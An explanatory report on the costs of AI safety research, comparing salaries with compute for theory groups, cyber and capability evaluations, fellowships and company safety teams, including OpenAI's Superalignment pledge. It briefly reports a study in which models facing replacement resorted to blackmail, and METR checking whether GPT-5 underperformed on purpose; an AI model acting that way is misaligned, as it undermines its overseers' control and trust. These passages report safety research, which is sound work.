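Resolution's plan works only if money can speed up theory. Resolution wants to bring theorists from several areas into one organization, partly because ideas move too slowly between separate groups. If groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have time for only a handful of exchanges.

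Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder so far, confirmed its $160 million grant six weeks after their first conversation. The grant consists of a $108 million base and a conditional $52 million. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and for shared infrastructure. Resolution will pay its planned 40 to 80 staff well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, though it won't match the stock that AI companies offer.

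The announcement doesn't give the length of the grant or the split between people and compute, but a rough calculation shows how unusual the budget could be. If Resolution employs an average of 50 people for three years at a loaded cost of $500,000 per person per year, staff would cost $75 million. That would leave $33 million of the base funding, or $220,000 per person per year, for compute and grants to others. ARC spent about $8,000 per theorist on all its information technology. If the conditional $52 million also went entirely to compute, people would account for slightly less than half of the $160 million total.

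Resolution may want still more. When it launched, it hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million initially, and at least ten times as much later if it could show that many lines of automated research were working in parallel. It expects most of its impact to come if automation is very successful, which would require a lot of tokens.

Irving's main reason for putting resources into theory is that a computer can check a proof. AI models are better at tasks with a clear right answer, because developers can train them by rewarding correct answers. A model working on a theorem can also check its result without human help. An experiment is harder to judge, because a good result may come from a mistake in the setup or may not carry over to a larger model.

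Resolution also expects theory to help people decide which automated research to trust. Agents can produce plausible results far faster than anyone can read them. Suppose they produce 1,000 bad ideas, and that a mathematical check and an experiment would each let through one bad idea in ten. Either check alone would leave 100 for people to catch, but using both would leave only 10 if their mistakes are unrelated. One researcher could then supervise many more agents.

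Irving adds that AI companies do hardly any theory, so an outside group can try theoretical approaches that these far better-funded companies are not already trying.

Resolution has several doubts about its plan. Its theorems will be about simplified versions of AI systems, so even a correct proof could miss whatever makes a real system dangerous. Some decisions will depend on research judgment, where mistakes can be very hard to catch. Resolution is also not confident that automation will work in time, even if the models are honestly trying to help. Irving expects strongly diminishing returns from putting more tokens or processor time into one area, which is one reason for Resolution to fund several.

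Resolution predicts that much of the daily work will consist of writing instructions for coding agents, building tools that let one company's model check the work of another's, and testing which ways of working are best. In its view, this will look more like ordinary programming with AI, with people and models building something large together, than like leaving a model alone with a list of famous problems.

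### Other groups that use AI for theory

RESI also plans to use AI from the start. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, an AI researcher who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. The institute is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and will have working groups and a program for visitors from several fields, including economics and law.

RESI intends to build software that lets AI agents help at every stage of theoretical research. The agents would suggest ideas, look for weaknesses in definitions, write and check proofs, and turn theory into experiments. This goes further than using models as proof assistants, because it includes some of the conceptual work. So far it is a plan with no results to judge it by.

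Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and wrote in *Returning to ARC* that its researchers already use AI extensively. ARC is now hiring an automation lead to build better tools, organize its use of AI, and secure access to models and compute. A theory group would have had little reason to create this role until recently.

### What tokens can buy

A result in cryptography shows what this kind of work can cost. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. One researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use.

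Sixty hours of a person's time would cost $7,500 at $125 an hour, the rate for a nonprofit researcher in the earlier example. Tokens would then account for 93% of the cost, almost the reverse of the proportions at ARC in 2024. The $100,000 is about 37% of the annual cost of a theorist at ARC, which is cheap for a result that experts had missed in two years of review.

Budgeting $100,000 per discovery would be a mistake, though, because that figure is the price of one success and doesn't reflect how often similar attempts fail. HAWK was also an ideal target. Cryptographers had long ago defined what it means to break a signature scheme, and HAWK's designers had stated exactly what an attacker should be unable to do, so the model had a precise goal and other people could check whether it had reached it.

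Alignment often lacks such a definition. Suppose a model proves that a training method never produces an AI that deceives its users, where "deceives" means stating something that the AI represents internally as false. Even if the proof is correct, an AI trained this way could still mislead people by leaving out important facts. Spending another $100,000 on checking the proof would not reveal the problem, because the error is in the definition and someone has to notice it there.

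For this reason, tokens have changed proof work more than conceptual work. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it takes research judgment that models still lack. Christiano expects that AI conceptual research may remain "slop" for some time, with models producing work that looks good in the short term. People would still have to do the difficult thinking, and they might struggle to understand a model's ideas quickly enough to use them.

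Cheaper proofs can still speed up conceptual work indirectly. Researchers can test a definition by seeing what follows from it. RESI points out that in cryptography, a new construction can reveal the right concept, and an impossibility proof can show that researchers should restate the problem. Irving hopes that people will be able to try out definitions while models propose conjectures and prove them or find counterexamples.

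The serial-time formula also applies to one person. Suppose a theorist needs five days to think of a definition and 20 more to test whether it is useful. In a working year of 250 days, the theorist can try ten definitions. If models cut the testing to one day, the number rises to about 42. Cutting the testing to nothing would raise it only to 50, because each definition still takes five days of thought.

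If each test used $5,000 of tokens, 42 tests would cost $210,000, compared with $270,100 for the theorist. Tokens would rise from almost nothing to 44% of the total, even though the theorist would still do all the thinking. Whether the money is well spent depends on how good the 42 definitions are. A theorist who used to give up on bad ideas after an afternoon might now spend $5,000 testing each one.

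Models may also get better at choosing definitions. Irving thinks their skill at tasks without a clear right answer lags behind their skill at mathematics, but probably not by years. If so, conceptual work could soon change as much as proof work has. The evidence for this is still mostly forecasts and plans, whereas proof work has results and at least one price. A group that mainly proves theorems now has good reason to budget for tokens, but one still looking for the right question should expect to spend most of its money on salaries.

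## Technical work for governance

Technical governance work ranges from writing documents to building hardware, so its budgets vary more than those of theory groups. Standards and analysis cost little besides salaries. Evaluations also need outside experts and a budget for running models, while research on verifying compliance needs equipment and security testing.

### Standards and analysis

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how AI developers report tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. A developer that compares a model with people must report at least how much time the people had and what resources they could use. People who had too little time or help would score badly, which could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

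Writing such rules takes reading, drafting and long discussions with the people who will have to follow them. Three people working on a standard for a year would cost $750,000, at the loaded nonprofit figure of $250,000 each used earlier. Adding $20,000 for travel and $5,000 for AI tools brings the total to $775,000, 97% of which is for staff.

A standard can have a much larger effect on other organizations' compute budgets. If it requires ten runs of every test instead of one, each developer pays ten times as much for model access.

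### What a test costs to build

An evaluator pays once to build a test and again for every run, and the two costs can be far apart. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an example in December 2026. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into by itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest one so far, Zero Energy. The designers of an earlier range had planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none.

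Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the cyber test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours.

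If five people worked on the range full time at $250,000 a year each, five months of work cost about $521,000, not counting any fee paid to SpecterOps. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, so building the range cost roughly 260 times as much as testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it. The team size is a guess, but even one person would have cost about $104,000.

The best single run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with making one. The contrast doesn't show whether the model is better than a human attacker, but it matters to whoever has to pay for both building the test and running it.

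Written questions are cheaper to build. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a test covering many academic disciplines, paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to prepare and clean its data, or about $1,300 each. An AI model grades the answers, so 18 experts also had to check whether its grades agreed with human judgment.

AI models can't yet take over the work of designing evaluations. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on the latest tests by METR, the evaluation nonprofit that began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. One task asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

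### Paying people to take tests

Many evaluations also need a human baseline, a measurement of how well or how quickly people do the same tasks. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so it has to pay people to attempt its tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes METR's first large set of baselines. People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours and gave human times for 148 of the 169 tasks. METR's job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, the 2,529 hours would cost between $253,000 and $632,000, or about $1,700 to $4,300 for each of the 148 tasks.

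Some of that money pays for attempts that the researchers later discard. For one group of tasks, they kept 286 of about 460. They dropped failures, attempts at tasks outside the study, and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. METR recorded participants' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and someone had to review the recordings.

Other groups pay differently. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, paid biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a five-hour limit, which is $40 an hour for someone who used the full time. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI models and people choose experiments, paid each of its 24 experts to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At $100 an hour, the reading alone would cost between $9,600 and $38,400.

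Low pay can bias comparisons between models and human experts. A biologist on a flat fee earns more per hour by finishing early, whereas METR's bonuses rewarded people for succeeding as well as for being fast. If the experts don't try hard, a regulator may wrongly conclude that a model outperforms them.

Baselines also become expensive as tasks get longer. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). At $100 an hour, three attempts at an eight-hour task cost $2,400. Three attempts at a task that takes 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, cost $48,000, and it may be hard to find three qualified people with a month to spare. METR's latest tests include tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Estimates are much cheaper than baselines but easier to get wrong.

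### When running costs more than building

The number of runs at which the two costs are equal is:

Break-even runs = cost of building the test ÷ cost of one run

Zero Energy cost $521,000 to build and costs $168 a run with GPT-6.2 Astra, so total spending on runs would match the build cost after about 3,100 runs. At 12 runs per model, AISI would have to test 258 models at that price to get there. With GPT-6 Astra, which costs $429 a run, it would take about 1,200 runs.

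If an expert also spends four hours reading the record of each attempt, at $125 an hour, the cost of a run rises from $168 for model access alone to $668. Break-even then comes after about 780 runs, but three-quarters of the running cost is labor.

Runs on ordinary benchmarks are far cheaper. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. Testing one AI agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Scoring usually adds little. *Video2World* (2026), which tests coding agents, spent about $9,700 on model access. Its scoring took 286 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $800 even at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour.

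These small costs add up across many models and repeated attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. One attempt by each model at each task makes 5,928 runs, and ten attempts, the number *ABC-Bench* uses, would make 59,280. Ten attempts would cost about $119,000 at $2 a run, less than half of the lower estimate for METR's human baselines, or about $593,000 at $10 a run, close to the upper estimate.

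Developers also run tests while building a model or agent. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a common software benchmark costs several hundred dollars, and that a pass through a harder one can cost over $2,200. A team that makes 50 passes at $2,200 each spends $110,000, and outsiders may never see most of the results.

Longer tasks make each run more expensive. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's earlier ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. On another benchmark, a model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. When AISI limited runs to 50 million tokens, they cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $60 for 50 million, a billion tokens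 would cost $1,200.

The next table compares a task that takes a person an hour with one that takes a 40-hour week. It assumes staff need 10 hours to design and check the short task and 40 hours for the long one.

| | One-hour task | One-week task |
|---|---|---|
| Design and checking, at $125 an hour | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Three human attempts, at $100 an hour | $300 | $12,000 |
| Total cost of building | $1,550 | $17,000 |
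| Model access for one run | $2 | $1,200 |
| Break-even runs | 775 | 14 |

If each model is run ten times, the total cost of running the short task exceeds the cost of building it during tests of the 78th model. For the long task, this happens during tests of the second model. The result depends heavily on the price of tokens. At $200 per billion tokens, which is AISI's average price if the runs used their full allowance, the cost of running the long task would not match the cost of building it until the 85th run, during tests of the ninth model.

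An evaluator can save money by stopping runs early, but this changes the result. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours. A regulator who saw only the result from the lower limit would badly underestimate the models. This evaluation is compute-bound, because the tasks already exist and hiring another designer would not correct the estimate. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further improvement of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

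Many tests become too easy before they reach break-even. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer, and METR reported in early 2026 that models had nearly exhausted its expanded set of tasks. If a $521,000 range is useful for only five models at 12 runs each, building it costs about $8,700 per run, and model access adds $168. Evaluators in that position need people to design the next test far more than they need extra tokens.

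A test can still be useful after a model has solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, a difference that a pass-or-fail score would not show. AISI also plans to test other companies' models on the range. It mistakenly gave the OpenAI models too much access to internal systems at the start. The next version will separately test models that start outside the network and models that already have a foothold in it, so AISI can reuse some of its work.

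### Verifying compliance

Some research on verifying compliance, for example with a limit on the size of training runs, is analysis and has the same costs as standards work. But a team that wants to build a working verification device needs engineers, parts and people to test its security by attacking it.

Astralis Foundation and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, expected to give about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The funders wanted to support work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, for example by acting as neutral parties who verify agreements. Writers and people who organize meetings could also apply, so hardware may get only a small part of the money.

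Suppose a team wins $2 million to build a device that records the traffic between AI servers, so that an inspector can tell whether they are training a large model. Three engineers work on it for 18 months. The budget is made up, but it uses the same prices for staff and chips as the earlier examples:

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three engineers for 18 months | $1,125,000 | 56% |
| Eight H100s at $30,000 each, plus $60,000 for the server | $300,000 | 15% |
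| Three versions of the device | $150,000 | 8% |
| Outside team paid to break or deceive it | $250,000 | 13% |
| Laboratory, legal advice and travel | $175,000 | 9% |

The team buys the server because it has to open the machine and attach equipment, which a cloud company probably wouldn't allow. Pricing the server by the GPU-hour would therefore understate what the project needs, because the processors might sit idle most of the time and still be essential.

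Security testing takes a large share because the device has to give accurate readings even if its owner tries to falsify them. If the outside team finds a way to send false readings, the engineers may have to start again. Four more months of their time would cost $250,000 and another version of the device about $50,000, so even after a hardware failure, most of the added cost would be labor.

A grant of $100,000 would pay for less than five months of one engineer's time. That could fund a good design or an analysis of likely attacks, but not a prototype that has been tested against attacks.

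### Access, clearance and cooperation

Some of this work can stop for lack of access to a model, even when a team has plenty of money for people and compute. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with safeguards against hacking switched off. Another group could build the same test network, but the public model might refuse to attack it. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users and monitors how they use it.

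Access can also be short. Constantin reported that AISI tested the pre-release model from November 10 to 13. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. Such short access periods are one reason to pay engineers to build good testing software beforehand. The system that Kapoor and colleagues built spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

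Evaluators also depend on what companies will tell them. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in its measurements, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Cooperation usually comes with conditions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on missing evidence. Readers still have to take METR's word for much of the assessment, and another evaluator could not check it by spending more money.

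Waiting for security clearance can delay tests that rely on classified information. A team studying attacks on power grids would benefit from knowing how real attackers work, but governments classify much of that information. If clearance takes six months, a new researcher with a loaded cost of $250,000 a year costs $125,000 before seeing any classified material. The team needs to find other work for that person in the meantime or hire someone who already has clearance.

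Willing participants can be hard to find. METR ran a trial to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, which required them to do some work without AI. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with most, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. Higher pay might have persuaded some of them, but METR decided to change its methods.

Delays like these are expensive because salaries continue. If a company takes three months to approve access, a five-person evaluation team costs $312,500 while it waits to start a test that may need only $2,000 of model access.

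## Empirical work on models

An experiment on an AI model can cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to more than the salaries of everyone working on the experiment. In the cheapest experiments, researchers only ask existing models questions. Other kinds need more processor time, roughly in this order from least to most: fine-tuning (giving a finished model some extra training), studying a model's internals, reinforcement learning, and training a model from scratch.

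### Five kinds of experiment

The Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays newcomers to do safety research for four months, has produced examples of the first three. In one project that Anthropic lists, fellows put 16 frontier models into simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, some models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail.

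Such a study can be very cheap. Testing 50 versions of the blackmail story on 16 models, 20 times each, takes 16,000 runs, which would cost $800 at five cents per short conversation. With longer tasks at about $2 a run, as on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, the same number of runs would cost $32,000.

Fine-tuning small open models usually costs little per run, but a good experiment needs many runs. Another group of fellows studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on those numbers develops the same preference. This happens only when the teacher and student share a base model.

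To check that last point with four base models, a team has to try all 16 pairings of teacher and student. Testing five traits, with five repeats of each, brings the total to 400 runs. If each run takes an assumed five GPU-hours, including writing the data and testing the student, the runs take 2,000 GPU-hours. If the published runs are a fifth of the project's total compute, as in the earlier nonprofit example, the project needs 10,000 GPU-hours, or $27,400 at $2.74 an hour.

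Researchers often have to build tools before they can study a model's internals. Fellows released an open-source method for drawing attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model took to reach an answer. If nobody has studied a model this way, a team may first have to train a second network to translate the model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. Training ten versions of that network at 1,000 GPU-hours each, then using another 10,000 GPU-hours for experiments with them, would cost $54,800.

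The cost could also be far larger. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers thought that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet (roughly, every concept it represents) would take much more compute than training the model had. They couldn't say how many features there were, so they had no clear stopping point.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding the results the developer wants. It is expensive because the model must generate each attempt before learning from it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, nearly all of them for reinforcement learning. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that cost about $403,000. An alignment team would rarely need a model that large, but it would usually need at least two runs to compare models trained with and without a safety measure.

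Some questions require training a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data makes it harder to teach a model that material later. An existing model would already have been trained on those texts, so they trained several new models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens.

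A common rule of thumb gives the cost of one such model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.28 × 10²² operations

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so one model takes about 15,800 GPU-hours and costs $43,000. Six models, plus an equal amount of compute for pilots and failed runs, would take about 190,000 GPU-hours and cost $520,000.

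The next table assumes that each project took two years of researcher time at $250,000 a year. DeepSeek's GPU-hours and the cost of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs are published figures. The GPU-hours for fine-tuning and internals are also assumptions, and those for training from scratch come from the calculation above.

| Type of experiment | Experiment compute | Compute as a share of the total | H100s per researcher, running all year |
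|---|---|---|---|
| Querying existing models, 21,730 agent runs | $40,000 | 7% | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning small open models, 10,000 GPU-hours | $27,400 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Studying internals, 20,000 GPU-hours | $54,800 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning at the scale of R1, 147,000 GPU-hours | $403,000 | 45% | 8.4 |
| Training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, 190,000 GPU-hours | $520,000 | 51% | 10.8 |

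The last column converts each bill, including the one for commercial models, into H100s at $2.74 an hour. Only the last project reaches the break-even point, which is just over 10 H100s at that price and about 11 at $2.50. The first three are so far below it that the staff estimate could be off by half without changing which cost is larger.

### What makes compute overtake salaries

The type of experiment matters less than the number of runs and the cost of each. Model size, repeats and conditions multiply one another, so a few reasonable improvements to a cheap study can turn it into an expensive one. Here is the subliminal learning project again, with each row keeping the changes from the row above:

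| Change to the project | GPU-hours | Experiment compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, with 8-billion-parameter models | 10,000 | $27,400 | 5% |
| Use 70-billion-parameter models | 87,500 | $240,000 | 32% |
| Repeat each condition ten times instead of five | 175,000 | $480,000 | 49% |
| Compare six base models instead of four | 394,000 | $1,080,000 | 68% |

For the first change, cost is assumed to grow in proportion to model size, which is roughly true of training. Repeats matter because training involves chance, and one lucky run can look like a discovery. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many. Going from four base models to six raises the number of pairings from 16 to 36.

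A reviewer could reasonably ask for any of these changes, and together they would multiply the compute bill by almost 40. But the team may not need them all. It could run the original plan on small models, then test one trait on the large models with one matching and one mismatched pair. At five repeats each, that adds only ten large runs. If failures and exploration add the same proportion as before, the total rises to about 12,200 GPU-hours, and compute takes up 6% of the budget.

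The saving depends on research judgment. If the effect fades with size for some traits and not others, a team that tests only the owl trait could draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. A careful researcher would test the trait most likely to be an exception.

Long agent tasks can have the same effect without any training. The 16,000 runs in the blackmail example cost $800 as short conversations and $32,000 at $2 each. At $60 each, the top of the UK AI Security Institute's range, they would cost $960,000, nearly twice as much as two researcher-years.

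The break-even figure of 11 processors per researcher is an annual average, so peak use can be much higher. Two researchers at break-even could use 22 processors all year, or about 580 for two weeks and none for the rest of the year. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning ran on 512 processors at once. A small team that rented that many for 12 days at Nebius's on-demand price would pay about $660,000 instead of $403,000, and compute's share of its total cost would rise from 45% to 57%.

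### What fellowships pay for

Fellowships are the clearest published guide to how funders divide money between people and compute, because they advertise both amounts. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month and a monthly compute budget of up to $16,000 for technical work or up to $8,000 for non-technical work.

The compute allowance for fellows has grown quickly. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for 12 weeks. By autumn, it offered $5,000 a month for the fellow and $8,000 for compute. Anthropic paid fellows in its cohorts starting in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute.

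| Fellowship | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | 44% |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 62% |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | $6,400 | up to $8,000 | 56% |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | 71% |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | about $16,700 | about $15,000 | 47% |

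The compute allowance for a technical fellow at MATS doubled twice in three cohorts, while the stipend rose by 28%. Higher H100 prices explain little of the increase in the allowance. The program may have found that fellows were running out of compute or that their experiments had become more ambitious, or it may have had more money.

Anthropic's allowance is almost as large, but it makes up a smaller share of the total because the fellows earn much more. The company has kept the allowance at about $15,000 a month for its January 2027 cohort.

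These percentages overstate compute's share of the full cost because a stipend is only part of what a fellow costs. MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel and an office, and gives each fellow a research manager. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* puts the stipend at $19,200 for 12 weeks, and the compute budget for a technical fellow would be up to $48,000. If the extras cost $15,000 per fellow, compute's share falls from 71% to 58%. For an Anthropic fellow, two hours a week of a mentor's time at $750 an hour would add $6,500 a month and lower compute's share from 47% to 39%.

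The allowances may also overstate spending on experiments. MATS sets a maximum, and some fellows will spend less. Either program's compute money might also pay for research tokens.

Even so, a technical fellow at MATS can use far more compute than the researchers in the earlier nonprofit example. At $2.74 an hour, $48,000 buys about 17,500 GPU-hours, enough to run almost nine H100s for the whole program. The same usage over a full year would be about 76,000 GPU-hours per person, compared with 6,700 in the example. If the fellow cost as much as a nonprofit researcher, compute would be 45% of the total cost.

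That budget is ample for the first three kinds of experiment, and would pay for the 400 fine-tuning runs more than eight times over. But it would cover only one model of the size in *Deep Ignorance*, with no second model for comparison, or about an eighth of the compute that went into R1. Anthropic says its fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, which fits a budget of this size.

MATS calls reducing the risks from AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, yet it offers technical fellows two and a half times as much money for compute as for living expenses. This spending is compatible with a talent shortage, because the fellows are learning to do research, and newcomers learn slowly if they can't afford to run experiments. But MATS exists to train people, so it also has a reason to emphasize a shortage of researchers.

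The ratio changes again for more senior people. Anthropic is recruiting professors, founders and senior engineers for a residency that pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It argues that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve. Residents also get a compute budget, but Anthropic doesn't say how much. If it were the same $15,000 a month that fellows get, compute would make up 26% to 34% of the combined spending on pay and compute.

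### When a company allocates compute

A safety team inside an AI company usually can't choose between another hire and more processors by comparing prices, because managers approve hires and allocate processors through separate processes. A team may have permission to hire five people but no way to exchange two of those positions for GPU-hours, even if it would prefer to.

The market price of a GPU-hour is also a worse measure of what the company gives up. When every processor is busy, running a safety experiment takes time from training the company's next model or serving customers. Managers may value an hour of that time at much more than $2.74, especially shortly before a product launch. The safety team then doesn't get the processors, even though its experiment would look cheap to an outside funder.

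This makes influence within the company a kind of research input. A nonprofit with $100,000 can rent processors without persuading anyone that its project matters more than a new product. A company team has access to unreleased models and many more processors, but someone has to persuade the company to give the team a share of those processors, and may have to do so again every few months.

Gan (2026) formalizes the problem in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, while a regulator tries to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The regulator also limits how much service customers lose and how long each advance can be delayed. Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research.

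Taking compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers have to wait longer for better models. Which is better depends on how much customers would gain when the company finishes its period of rapid progress. If they would gain a great deal, delay is a large loss and the compute should come from customers. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

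In the model's main case, taking compute from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. I trust the comparison between the two sources of compute more than the size of the reductions, because the size depends on how quickly safety research turns compute into useful knowledge, which nobody has measured well.

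### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra processors, known as "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned the team down.

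The team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. Older chips do less work per GPU-hour, so the team's share of useful computing may have been even smaller.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the last year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 processors by July 2023, the first reading would give the team 20,000 of them for four years, and the second would give it 5,000. For a team of about 25, that would be 800 processors per person under the first reading and 200 under the second.

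The words "to date" also tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the pledged share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If the total doubled every year, the same 20,000 processors would be 2.5% of it three years later. Many people nevertheless remembered the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

In 2024, when US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, the company described it as a commitment to AI safety over several years. This description could cover work by other teams, while the original promise was to one effort. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. But the team that was supposed to use the compute no longer existed by May 2024.

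Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. But Leike said publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. Five of the sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned, but another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

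The sources also said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to get the team its compute. Hiring another 25 researchers would not have replaced that influence and might have left less compute for each person. The team still published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

A better promise would specify the number of GPU-hours per quarter, the type of chip, and who may use them. The team could then plan a run of several months, and outsiders could check whether the company had kept the promise.

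### How much compute safety gets now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. By Anthropic's published estimate, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026), and research and development driven by AI itself used about 12%.

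Six percent of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimated for 2025 would be $246 million, enough to pay for about 164 researchers at $1.5 million each.

The 2026 figure should be much higher. If 60% of the third quarter's $9.8 billion compute bill went to research and development, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, then 6% of that spending is about $350 million a quarter, or $1.4 billion a year. That would pay for more than 900 researchers at a company with about 5,300 staff. Anthropic would therefore spend more on safety compute than on safety staff, unless more than one in six employees works on safety.

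Both figures are rough because they apply one week's share to months or years of spending. A large training run or a deadline that week could easily have changed that share. "Safety work" is also broader than alignment research, and a few large jobs could account for most of the hours.

The share of compute a company reports spending on safety depends heavily on whether it counts monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest internal work, which adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This overhead is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and supports ongoing operations rather than research. But if a company monitored 30% of its research computing this way and counted the overhead as safety, it could report that nearly 6% of its compute went to safety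 without running any alignment experiments.

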